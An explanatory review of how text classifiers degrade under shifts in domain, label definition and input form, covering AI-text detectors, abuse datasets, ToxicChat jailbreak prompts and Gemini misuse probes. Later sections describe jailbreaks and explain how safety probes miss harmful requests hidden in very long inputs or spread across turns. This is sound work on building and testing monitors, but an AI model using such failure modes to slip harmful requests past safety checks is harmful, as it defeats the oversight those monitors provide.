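In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a plain detector. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, separately on each of four benchmarks. On held-out data from the benchmark it was trained on, the detector roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors it was compared with, so a weak design does not explain its failures on other data.

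Shen and colleagues first changed only the domain. They used MAGE, a benchmark of 437,000 texts from ten domains and 27 generators. They trained on nine domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every domain. Besides AUROC, they measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is the share of machine texts that score above a threshold exceeded by only 1% of human texts. This measure suits the task because a false accusation can do serious harm.

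| Test data | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, all domains in training | 0.982 | 80% |
| Held-out domain, average of ten | 0.934 | 59% |
| Best held-out domain (online debates) | 0.987 | 87% |
| Worst held-out domain (news) | 0.825 | 27% |

On average, AUROC falls by 5 points and recall by 21. Recall can fall more because AUROC weights every pair of one human and one machine text equally, while recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. Suppose 5% of human texts score above every machine text and the rest score below every machine text. AUROC is then 0.95, but the threshold lies among those top human texts, so the detector finds no machine text.

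Even the 59% is optimistic, because users would need a sample of human texts from the new domain to place the threshold correctly. Without one, they would have to keep a threshold from the source data. Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts from the ten held-out domains, half of them human. Of the human texts, 60.4% had a machine score of at least 0.95, so at any threshold up to 0.95 the detector wrongly flags most human writing from domains it was not trained on. AUROC stays high because most machine texts score even higher.

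The detector also gave 99.4% of the texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident labels were right. Nearly all the errors were human texts labelled as machine-generated. Having a person check the texts with middling scores, a common safeguard, would catch hardly any of the errors here because only 0.6% of the texts had such scores.

Shen and colleagues don't identify which features caused this. The detector may have learned what human writing looks like in the nine training domains and treated the absence of those signs as evidence of a machine. That would lead it to mislabel human writing from other domains as machine-generated, but their experiments don't test this explanation.

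They also trained a detector on each benchmark and tested it on the others, which can change both the domain and the generators. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID student theses and paper abstracts, and MIRAGE texts from five domains. Each cell gives AUROC and then recall at 1% false positives:

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 100% | 0.533 / 3% | 0.785 / 34% | 0.752 / 26% |
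| MAGE | 0.931 / 53% | 0.982 / 80% | 0.718 / 4% | 0.787 / 24% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83% | 0.551 / 4% | 0.997 / 92% | 0.828 / 38% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89% | 0.605 / 12% | 0.920 / 4% | 0.976 / 78% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE finds only 4% of the machine texts in FAID, despite a high AUROC of 0.920 on that dataset.

Training on several benchmarks at once does not reliably solve the problem. Shen and colleagues trained three variants of a detector on three pooled benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. The best variant had an AUROC of 0.997 on IntelLabs and 0.868 on MIRAGE, slightly better than any detector trained on a single other benchmark. On FAID it had 0.828, well below the 0.920 of a detector trained on MIRAGE alone. On MAGE it had 0.610, not far above chance. Pooling benchmarks does not help much if the fourth is unlike all of them.

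Some labelled texts from the new domain help. Shen and colleagues trained a version of the detector so that a few small updates would adapt it to a new domain, then gave it ten human and ten machine texts from the held-out domain. Average recall at 1% false positives rose from 59% to 62.5%, though it fell in some domains. They then averaged the scores of the adapted and original detectors, giving the original more weight the further its score was from 0.5. This raised average recall to 69%, closing about half the gap to the 80% for familiar domains, and improved recall in nine of the ten domains. The true gain may be smaller, because they chose this way of combining scores after trying several on the same tests.

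The combined detector still needs a new threshold. If the original score is 0.95, the formula gives it a weight of 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whatever the adapted detector returns. Higher original scores raise this minimum. All the human texts that the original detector confidently mislabelled therefore stay above 0.85. The combined detector ranks the texts better, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would repeat all of those errors.

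### From party manifestos to parliamentary speeches

In political science, a transfer between two quite different kinds of text worked much better. Trained coders for the Manifesto Project label statements in party manifestos by topic. In *Cross-Domain Topic Classification for Political Texts*, Osnabrügge, Ash and Morelli (2021) wanted to use these labels to classify speeches in the New Zealand Parliament without having to label thousands of speeches for training.

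The researchers trained a logistic regression on 115,410 English-language manifesto statements, using weighted counts of words and short phrases, and applied it to 290,456 speeches. To check the results, they hired the coder who had labelled New Zealand's manifestos for the project. The coder assigned a topic to each of 4,165 randomly chosen speeches, which took 52.5 hours.

| | Manifestos | Speeches | Always guessing the speeches' most common topic |
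|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 44 narrow topics | 54% | 41% | 19% |
| Accuracy, 8 broad topics | 64% | 51% | 26% |

People also find this task hard, so an accuracy of 41% is better than it may sound. When three more trained coders labelled 250 of the speeches, they agreed with one another about as often as the classifier agreed with them. Part of the loss in accuracy is also due to length, because a manifesto statement is usually about one topic, while a speech can cover several and still gets only one label. In a smaller check on 150 speeches from the US House of Representatives, accuracy was 44% for the narrow topics and 52% for the broad ones.

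Accuracy varied widely between topics, which the averages don't show. The classifier found 77% of the manifesto statements about education and 75% of the speeches about it. For law and order, it did better on speeches than on manifestos. For ten topics, all of them rare, its accuracy on the speeches was zero. Osnabrügge and colleagues advise against using the labels for topics that transferred poorly.

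The classifier and the coders can also make different kinds of error even when their agreement rates are similar. The classifier's wrong labels tended towards welfare in the manifestos and towards the political system in the speeches. It assigned 180 of the 720 speeches about the economy to the political system. It slightly overcounted the economy in the manifestos but undercounted it in the speeches. Anyone who compared how much attention parties give to the economy in manifestos and speeches would partly be measuring this difference in the classifier's errors.

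### What separates mild losses from severe ones

A classifier can perform almost as well on a new platform as on the one it was trained on. Wiegand and colleagues trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on the nearly random sample of tweets. The Wikipedia classifier had an F1 of 0.88 on held-out Wikipedia comments and 0.86 on the tweets. The Twitter classifier had an F1 of 0.87 on held-out tweets and 0.85 on the Wikipedia comments. The drop was much larger for the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which had an F1 of 0.80 on its own source and between 0.53 and 0.62 on the five other datasets.

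In the two datasets that transferred well, about 76% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words, compared with only 44% in the Waseem and Hovy data. People use insults on both Wikipedia and Twitter, so a classifier that relies on insults can be used on both. But the datasets with more explicit abuse were also sampled less selectively, so the comparison can't show whether the explicit abuse or the sampling made the difference. Yin and Zubiaga find no agreement in the wider literature on what makes a dataset transfer well. Some studies attribute better transfer to a larger share of abusive posts in the training data, yet the two datasets that transferred best for Wiegand and colleagues had the smallest shares.

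The manifesto study allows a finer comparison because the source and target stay the same while the topic varies. For each topic, Osnabrügge and colleagues measured how strongly each phrase was associated with the classifier's predictions, in the manifestos and in the speeches separately. They call the correlation between the two sets of values feature congruence. It is high when the same phrases are associated with the topic in both sets of texts. Topics with higher feature congruence also had higher accuracy on the speeches (a correlation of 0.70), but accuracy on the manifestos was more strongly correlated with it (0.79).

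This last result does not hold for data with strong shortcuts. Low accuracy on the source is a useful warning, because a topic with vague boundaries is hard to label in any corpus, but high accuracy is less reassuring because a shortcut raises it. Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of the Waseem and Hovy data because the scores on it were too high for a dataset with so little explicit abuse.

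Training on a broader source also matters, but results from AI-text detectors show that it is not enough. The detector trained only on peer reviews ranked texts from MAGE's ten domains barely better than chance, while the one trained on MAGE had an AUROC of 0.931 on peer reviews. Shen and colleagues also ran the MAGE detector on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. Its average recall at 1% false positives was 90%, higher than on MAGE. HC3 has only one generator, and one of its five domains, simple explanations from Reddit, has a counterpart in MAGE. On FAID's theses and abstracts, however, the same detector found 4% of the machine texts.

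Changing the domain can also reduce accuracy far more than changing the generator. FAID has three labels (human, machine and mixed), and the plain detector labeled 94% of familiar texts correctly. Accuracy was 93% on texts from new generators, but it fell to 73% on essays from an English language exam, even though the generators were familiar. Further training on a validation set of such essays raised it to 92%.

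A team can look for simple shortcuts before it labels anything new. Wiegand and colleagues recommend listing the words most strongly associated with each class and checking whether they are related to the label. If only a few are unrelated, the team can add randomly chosen posts that contain those words. In the toy example, suppose the team adds 1,000 random posts with the word "football", of which 20 are toxic. The chance that a post with the word is toxic falls from 82% to 28%, and flagging every mention of football no longer reduces the errors on the source. Adding posts only helps with words that somebody has noticed. Wiegand and colleagues suggest doing so for "announcer", "commentator", "football" and "sport" in the Waseem and Hovy data, and warn that the dataset contains other biased words.

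## When the same label means something different in the new data

Even a classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts can score badly on new data if the people who labelled that data defined the label differently. Suppose the newspaper has already labelled some of its comments as toxic, and the team scores its classifier against those labels. Where the two definitions differ, the classifier is marked wrong for correctly applying the definition it learned. This is a concept shift, which can come from a different codebook, annotators who read the same codebook differently, or a community with other norms.

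### One tweet under two codebooks

The team's classifier follows Perspective API's definition of toxicity, which covers rude comments likely to drive people out of a conversation. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) instead labelled a post in their OLID dataset as offensive if it contained an insult, a threat or any profanity, whether or not the post was aimed at anyone.

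One tweet in OLID celebrates being free after the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE". Its label is "offensive", with the subtype "untargeted". Under Perspective API's definition, it is hardly toxic, because it is rude to nobody and few people would leave a conversation over it.

Of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets, 551 are untargeted. Suppose none of these is toxic and the definitions of "toxic" and "offensive" agree on every other tweet. A model that applied the toxicity definition perfectly would then have a recall of 88% on OLID.

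Codebooks can define hate speech differently. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) counts insulting the members of a group as hate speech. The guidelines described in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) label insults to a group "offensive" and keep "hate" mainly for threats, incitement and calls for physical harm. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) labels a vulgar insult "abusive" when it targets one woman and "hate" when it targets all women. Waseem and Hovy count any tweet with a sexist slur as hate speech.

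A difference in definitions can greatly lower a classifier's score, even if the classifier applies its own definition perfectly. In *THOS* (2023), a dataset that labels hate speech and offensive language separately, about 55% of the hate speech contains no offensive language. A perfect detector of offensive language would therefore find only about 45% of the hate speech. A difference in definitions can also produce false positives. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) reports that 5.8% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset are hate speech and 77.4% are offensive but not hateful. A model that perfectly flagged both kinds would have a precision of about 7% when scored on hate speech alone.

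Researchers often merge labels to make datasets comparable. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) takes models trained to detect toxic Wikipedia comments and tests them on tweets labelled abusive, hateful, sexist or racist, counting all four labels as toxic. A politely worded stereotype can be sexist under Waseem and Hovy's criteria without being toxic in the sense of driving someone out of a conversation, so some of the measured errors may come from the merging. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) compares 18 datasets and finds that the number and types of labels still differ between them.

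### Comparing categories across six datasets

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of six English datasets. The written definitions were hard to compare. Waseem and Hovy list eleven criteria for hate speech, while Davidson and colleagues give a general description. Fortuna and colleagues found no definitions for a set of Wikipedia comments from a competition on the website Kaggle. Insults are supposed to be a subtype of toxicity in that dataset, yet 301 of its comments have the label "insult" but not "toxic".

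Fortuna and colleagues represented each category by the average of its posts' word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Davidson and colleagues' hate speech category was close to the "identity hate" category of the Kaggle comments, but its five nearest categories did not include Waseem and Hovy's hate speech category. Waseem and Hovy's sexism category was closer to Kaggle's toxicity category than to the misogyny category of another dataset. Yin and Zubiaga note that these distances are consistent with how poorly classifiers transfer between the Waseem and Davidson datasets.

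But word vectors also reflect topics and platforms. Two teams using the same codebook would get average vectors that are far apart if one collected posts about football and the other collected posts about immigration. The Kaggle categories are mostly close to one another, and Fortuna and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they all come from Wikipedia.

In a second experiment, they ran Perspective API's toxicity classifier on each category together with the harmless posts from the same dataset. For toxicity, F1 was higher on Davidson and colleagues' tweets than on the Kaggle comments, even though Perspective API uses the same categories as the Kaggle data. Much of this difference could come from the base rates. About 83% of the tweets are hateful or offensive, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.91. On the Kaggle comments, where about 10% are positive, it would give 0.18.

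The base rate can't explain every difference in F1. For hate speech, F1 was higher on Davidson and colleagues' tweets than on Hateval, a dataset about immigrants and women, even though Hateval had a larger share of positives (42% against 26%). But Davidson and colleagues found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list, which may have made the hateful ones easier to recognise. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most of the datasets are incompatible. Their experiments support this, but don't show how much of it is due to definitions and how much to sampling.

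### A privacy tagger on new court judgments

Codebooks can also differ on where a labelled passage begins and ends. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a model that marks personal information, such as names and addresses, so that software can remove it. It evaluates the model partly by exact-span F1, which counts a marked passage as correct only if its type and both boundaries match the gold label. If the gold labels mark "Amara" and "Bell" separately and the model marks "Amara Bell" as one name, the result is one false positive and two false negatives, even though the model found the whole name.

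An early version of the tagger reached an exact-span F1 of 86.4% on 746 development documents, many of them clinical and some of them court cases, but 42.5% on 200 passages from 20 new judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The training data already contained cases from the same court, but Graehl had converted their labels from another scheme to a new set. The new judgments had labels from the new set from the start. Graehl suspects that this mismatch contributed most to the drop, followed by the type of document and a lack of training data, but did not test these explanations separately.

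Other results in the paper show how much such conventions can affect scores. On 61 English documents, one language model's output scored 78.0% under exact-span rules. When Graehl joined neighbouring parts of names and accepted spans that overlapped by at least 80%, the same output scored 96.8%. The looser rule can merge two different people's names, so it is somewhat too generous. Even so, the 19-point gain is less than half of the 44 points lost on the court judgments.

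The early tagger also appears to have had a bigger problem than boundaries. Graehl tested it on the same sentences as a later model, which was trained on more varied text with labels from the new set. The early tagger had an exact-span F1 of 52.5%, against 73.2% for the later model. On character F1, which only measures whether the right characters are marked, it had 76.6% against 91.6%. It must have missed or wrongly marked a good deal of text outright. A definition mismatch could still be part of the reason, since codebooks also differ on which mentions count as personal information.

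### Annotators who disagree about the same text

Annotators can use the same codebook and still apply different definitions. Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech covers any targeted group, but their coders tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive. A model trained on these labels learns the coders' habits along with the written rule.

In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) examined a dataset of about 100,000 tweets. More than 10% are retweets, and most of these have inconsistent labels. In one example, a retweet is labelled "hate" and an identical copy is labelled "normal". Awal and colleagues suspect that different people labelled the copies. A classifier that uses only the text will give both copies the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

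*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each annotator as a separate data source. It uses "posterior drift" to mean a change in p(y | x) between sources, which is a form of concept shift. In one example, five annotators labeled the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative, so any single label a model gives it can match at most two of the five.

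Knowing something about the annotator can raise this ceiling, and Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain. Let ε be the chance that the most likely label for a text differs between two randomly drawn annotator profiles. Let γ be the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up once the profile is known. The best classifier with access to profiles then has an error rate at least γε/2 lower than the best classifier without them. If γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.4, the error rate is at least 10 percentage points lower.

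The experiment used sentences that annotators had rated from very negative to very positive on a five-point scale. The training set had 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, and the test set had 1,419 sentences and 878 annotators. One BERT model received only the sentence, while another also received the annotator's profile, with twelve items such as age, region, income and politics. The first predicted 49.1% of the individual ratings correctly and the second 90.5%.

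That very large gain probably doesn't carry over to annotators the model has never seen. Twelve personal details come close to identifying an individual, so if the same people labelled training and test sentences, the model could learn each person's habits. A second experiment is a better guide to how well the method works with new people. Zhu and colleagues predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews by 1,334 reviewers who were not in the training data. Instead of a profile, the model saw 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

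Disagreement also affects what a confidence score means. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would call a comment toxic. The majority label is "toxic", so a model that predicts majority labels well can give the comment a score close to 1, even though 40 people would disagree.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect for temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides a model's raw outputs by a single number. Dogah fitted this number once to single labels and once to the spread of human labels. The test data had about 50 labels per image, or 100 per sentence pair in a task about whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each label.

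Fitting to single labels gave a worse Brier score than fitting to the spread of labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Some gap was almost certain because the comparison method was tuned for that spread, so the size of the gap is more informative. It averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The models were only 50 to 53% accurate on one of the two language datasets, and the average gap on the other was 0.049. All the models were small by current standards, so the gap may differ for larger ones. Still, a score calibrated on majority labels is poor evidence that another group of annotators would agree with the label.

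### Relabelling a sample under the source codebook

A low score on the target data can mean that the model is making more errors or that the label has changed its meaning. The team can separate the two by having people label some of the target data again:

1. Draw a random sample of news comments that already have labels from the newspaper.
2. Ask annotators trained on the team's own codebook to label them again, without seeing the newspaper's labels or the model's output.
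3. Score the model against both sets of labels, and compare the results with the original test on social media posts.

Suppose the newspaper also counts harmless swearing as toxic, and the team relabels 1,000 comments. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Newspaper's labels | Team's codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 90 | 78 |
| False positives | 30 | 42 |
| False negatives | 110 | 22 |
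| Precision | 75% | 65% |
| Recall | 45% | 78% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The classifier had an F1 of 0.73 on the social media posts, so it applies the team's definition almost as well to news comments, and nearly all of the apparent loss comes from the change of definition. Of its 140 errors under the newspaper's labels, 88 are comments with harmless swearing that it was right not to flag under the team's definition. If F1 had stayed at 0.56 after relabelling, the team would have had to look for a fault in the model, such as a shortcut.

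The new annotators may also read the codebook differently from the original ones. To check this, the team can have them label some social media posts from the original test set, mixed in with the new data. If their labels agree with the original labels about as well as the original annotators agreed with each other, the comparison is sound. If not, the written codebook is not enough to reproduce the original labels.

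Osnabrügge and colleagues' study of political texts used much of this design. The same coder labelled both manifestos and speeches, so a change of codebook can't explain why accuracy fell. The coder needed about 45 seconds per speech, and at that pace relabelling 1,000 comments would take less than 13 hours.

If the team wants to measure toxicity by its own definition, it can keep the classifier and ignore the newspaper's labels. If it wants to predict which comments the newspaper would call toxic, it needs training labels that follow the newspaper's rules. Training on more social media posts labeled under the old codebook would only make the model better at applying the team's definition. A model that takes the definition as input along with the text, as some safety classifiers do with a written policy, may be able to apply the newspaper's definition without retraining.

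### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the change

Suppose two newspapers receive exactly the same comments, but one uses the team's definition of toxicity and the other also counts harmless swearing as toxic. The classifier gives each comment the same score at both newspapers, so its average confidence and the share of comments it flags are the same. But its F1 is 0.71 at one newspaper and 0.56 at the other.

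The formula for estimating the base rate also gives the same estimate for both newspapers. The classifier flags 12% of the comments at each, and with the error rates from the original test, the formula returns a base rate of 10%. That is correct for the first newspaper, but the true rate at the second is 20%.

Checks on unlabelled text cannot detect a concept shift directly. Everything the team can compute from the texts and the model's scores depends on p(x), the distribution of the texts, while a concept shift changes p(y | x), the probability of each label given the text, and can leave p(x) exactly as it was. In practice, a new definition often arrives with new topics or a new style, so a check may well raise an alarm. The topics or the style trigger that alarm, and they would do so even if the definition had not changed.

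Unlabelled text from a new source can hint at how that source uses the labels, if the team also has labelled data from many other sources. In the Amazon experiment, the training data included reviews and ratings from more than a thousand reviewers, so the model could guess a new reviewer's rating habits from their writing. With only one labelled source, a model can't learn how differences in writing relate to differences in labelling.

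The team can learn more by reading the newspaper's codebook, if there is one. They can predict the disagreement over the tweet that contains swearing before anyone labels a comment, just from OLID's rule that any profanity makes a post offensive.

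## When the form of the conversation changes

Social media posts and news comments are both short texts that one person writes for other people to read. Suppose the research team now wants to find toxic messages in chats with an AI assistant. Here users ask questions and give instructions instead of stating opinions, they may paste in whole documents, and some chats run over many turns. If the assistant can also operate software, much of the record is program output.

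A classifier returns a score for text in any form, as long as the text fits into its input. The score can be wrong because the new form hides the relevant part of the text, or because the training data contained nothing like that form. New forms also tend to come with new rules about what counts as harmful, so low measured accuracy can again reflect both worse classification and a changed definition of harm.

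### From public posts to chatbot prompts

People who abuse others on social media mostly do it openly. A chatbot user can instead ask politely for an insulting poem about a colleague, and a classifier that relies on insults to detect abuse will find none in the request.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, measured this with 10,166 real prompts to Vicuna, an early open-source chatbot. Of these prompts, 7.1% were toxic. The toxic prompts include jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, for example by asking it to play a character with no ethical restrictions. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat:

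| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech tweets | 23% | 16% | 0.19 | 8% |
| Jigsaw (online comments from a Kaggle competition) | 57% | 19% | 0.28 | 5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web) | 37% | 68% | 0.48 | 38% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with three older chatbots) | 60% | 47% | 0.52 | 32% |
| Six older datasets together | 50% | 37% | 0.43 | 5% |
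| ToxicChat | 76% | 69% | 0.72 | 84% |

The model trained on Jigsaw comments missed four out of five toxic prompts. Perspective API flagged only 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold of 0.7, although 91% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Prompts with higher Perspective scores were more often toxic, but no threshold separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well in a trial sample of 720.

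About a quarter of the toxic prompts are jailbreaks, which a codebook for online comments would not need to cover, so a small part of the gap comes from a change of definition. If every jailbreak counts as toxic, the figures imply that the Jigsaw model found about 24% of the other toxic prompts, while the model trained on ToxicChat found about 64%.

The ToxicChat model also had an advantage because its training and test prompts are random halves of one collection. The collection covers two weeks of a single website and used the same four annotators throughout. People copy jailbreaks from one another, so versions of the same prompt may be in both halves. That would help explain why this model flagged 84% of the jailbreaks but only 69% of all toxic prompts. The gap between 0.28 and 0.72 therefore reflects differences in topic, sampling and annotators as well as the change from comments to prompts.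 ConvAbuse, which also consists of conversations with chatbots, was the best of the older sources. Adding five other datasets to it made the result worse.

The way Lin and colleagues built the benchmark also affects the scores. To save work, they first ran Perspective API on 7,599 prompts. It scored 4,668 below about 0.04, and the researchers counted these as non-toxic without labelling them by hand. They hand-labelled the rest, plus 2,756 more prompts, and calculated precision, recall and F1 only on the hand-labelled prompts.

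This removes thousands of easy negatives, which raises the share of toxic prompts in the scored data from 7% to roughly 13%. At that base rate, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.23, so the Jigsaw model's 0.28 is only slightly better. The scores also exclude false positives among the removed prompts, so if the team ran one of these models on all prompts, its precision could only stay the same or fall.

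The filter may also have removed some toxic prompts that look least like toxic comments. It would have missed 1 of the 48 toxic prompts in the trial sample. With so few cases, the true share could be as high as 11%, which would make the benchmark somewhat easier than real traffic.

ToxicChat also contains only the first message of each conversation, so a high score on it doesn't measure how well a classifier handles conversations that start harmlessly and become harmful later. Adding the chatbot's reply to the input only raised F1 from 0.721 to 0.726.

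Since then, developers have built many guardrail models, classifiers that label prompts, replies or agent logs as safe or unsafe. Their scores on ToxicChat still vary widely. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested several recent guardrail models under one protocol and reports F1 scores of 0.54 for SingGuard-2B, 0.55 for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and 0.61 for Shieldstral-1.0-3B. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists 0.82 for a T5 language model trained on ToxicChat itself, but only 0.32 and 0.34 for the two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to catch attacks on a model's instructions, not toxic content in general.

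The two papers may not use exactly the same prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little. Chatbot prompts are familiar input for all of these models, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.82 probably has less to do with form than with what each model classifies as unsafe.

### From short to long inputs

A classifier can miss a harmful request just because the input is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect users who ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations for each one. The probe turns each token's activations into a score, then combines these scores into one for the whole input.

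The simplest way to pool is to take the mean of all the token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. It also computes a relevance value a for each token and weights the token by exp(a):

pooled score = Σ exp(a) · s / Σ exp(a)

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 6 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags inputs with a pooled score above 0. In the attention probe, the harmful tokens have a relevance of 5 and the others 0. (These numbers are invented.)

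| Pooling | With 50 other tokens | With 900,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.95 | −0.94 |
| Highest token score | 6 | 6 |

The mean fails because the harmful tokens are a tiny part of the long input, and attention fails for nearly the same reason. With a relevance of 5, each harmful token gets exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of any other token. That gives the harmful tokens 99% of the weight in the short input but only 0.8% in the long one. They would need a relevance of 9.8 to keep half the weight in the long input. But a relevance of 5 already lets the probe fit the short inputs it was trained on almost perfectly, so training does little to raise it further.

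Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs. They then tested them on prompts with an average of more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by placing a request before, after or between large amounts of program code. Miss rates are the shares of attacks that the probe did not flag:

| Probe | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
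|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe's miss rate rose from 10% to 88%, and it raised no false alarms on the long harmless inputs. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' statement that this kind of probe triggers too often on long inputs. The scores of both harmful and harmless inputs seem to have dropped below the threshold, which the researchers had set on short inputs, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught some of the missed attacks.

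Using only the highest-scoring tokens prevents dilution, because the rest of the input can't pull the score down. But the longer the input, the more likely it is that a harmless token will score high by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. Two other variants that used the highest token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless inputs.

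As a compromise, the rolling-window probe uses the highest attention-weighted average from any ten consecutive tokens. The other 900,000 tokens can't dilute that average, and one odd token usually has less influence than it would alone. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short inputs.

Adding long inputs to the training data also worked, with a miss rate of 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory, so software has to keep moving them in and out.

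These test prompts suit the window method because the harmful request is short and in one place, and the rest is code from public repositories. The low miss rates may not hold if a user spreads a harmful purpose across a long document. Some prompted models also do worse on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

Transfer between short and long text can also depend on direction. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect names, dates and citations that a language model had made up. They trained some probes on long answers and others on short answers to trivia questions, then tested each probe on both types of answer.

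On short answers, the probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on short text. On long answers, the probes trained on short text scored about 0.10 below those trained on long text, regardless of how many training examples they had.

Variety is a likely reason for this difference, because a long answer contains many kinds of names and dates in many contexts, while a trivia answer contains one. Dilution can't explain it, because Obeso and colleagues scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token, regardless of the length of the surrounding text.

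The comparison also favours long text in two ways. Each long training example has many labelled names and dates, while a trivia answer has only one, so the same number of examples provides far more labels. An AI system with web search also labelled the long answers for both training and testing, so probes trained on long answers could also learn that system's labelling patterns. When a person checked 50 of its labels, they agreed with 84%. If a team has to label both short and long answers but can collect only one kind of training data, these results suggest using long answers, though they come from only one study of one task.

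### From one turn to many

In the Gemini study, better pooling helped much more with long inputs than with multi-turn attacks, in which the first messages look harmless or ambiguous and the purpose only becomes clear later. The attention probe missed 36% of these attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 26%. But false alarms on harmless conversations about security rose from 3% to 11%, so the window probe may simply have flagged more conversations of both kinds. Training on long inputs didn't help much either, with a miss rate of 29%. The training data for all of the probes included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

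A conversation is also harder to label because the correct label can change from one turn to the next. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied this with questions that lack the information needed to answer them. In one of their conversations, a user wants to know how much money a bake sale will raise. The user mentions six trays, then twelve muffins per tray, then a price of two dollars, and finally that a quarter of the muffins will go to charity. The correct label is "underspecified" until that last message, when it becomes "answerable", with an answer of $108.

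The researchers first trained probes on single questions, some of which were missing information. These probes also worked well on a different dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 when transferred between two collections of maths problems.

They then applied the probes, without further training, to 1,661 points in 423 conversations like the one above. A language model computes its activations in a series of layers, and the probes had worked best on the middle and late layers. In three of the four language models tested, AUROC at these layers was now between 0.20 and 0.55. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, with turns that are missing information tending to score lower than complete ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct this. A user could reverse the scores, but would need labelled conversations to know that they should.

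Probes on the first one or two layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85, partly because of surface features of the text. The single-question probes labeled the task complete too early in 74% to 98% of the conversations, usually by one or two turns. The language model's own replies contributed to the probes' errors. In one of the four models, leaving them out raised the best AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83.

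Probes trained on conversations reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935, but a rule that used only how far through the conversation a turn came did as well, at 0.934. The probes' scores therefore don't establish a complete recovery. A turn's position predicts its label because the user reveals one piece of information per turn, so early turns are nearly always underspecified and late ones nearly always answerable. The rule scored this well even though Kamiński and colleagues had tried to weaken the link by making sure that in 21% of the conversations the user had said everything necessary before the last turn.

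Comparing only turns with the same number, such as all third turns, removes some of this advantage. The probes' average AUROC was then about 0.80. A simple classifier using weighted counts of the user's words scored 0.79 on the same comparison and 0.91 when all turns were compared together. The probes therefore show that the activations contain the information, but not that they detect anything beyond what the user's words reveal. Real users don't reveal facts at a fixed rate, so the score of 0.93 is probably too optimistic for ordinary chats.

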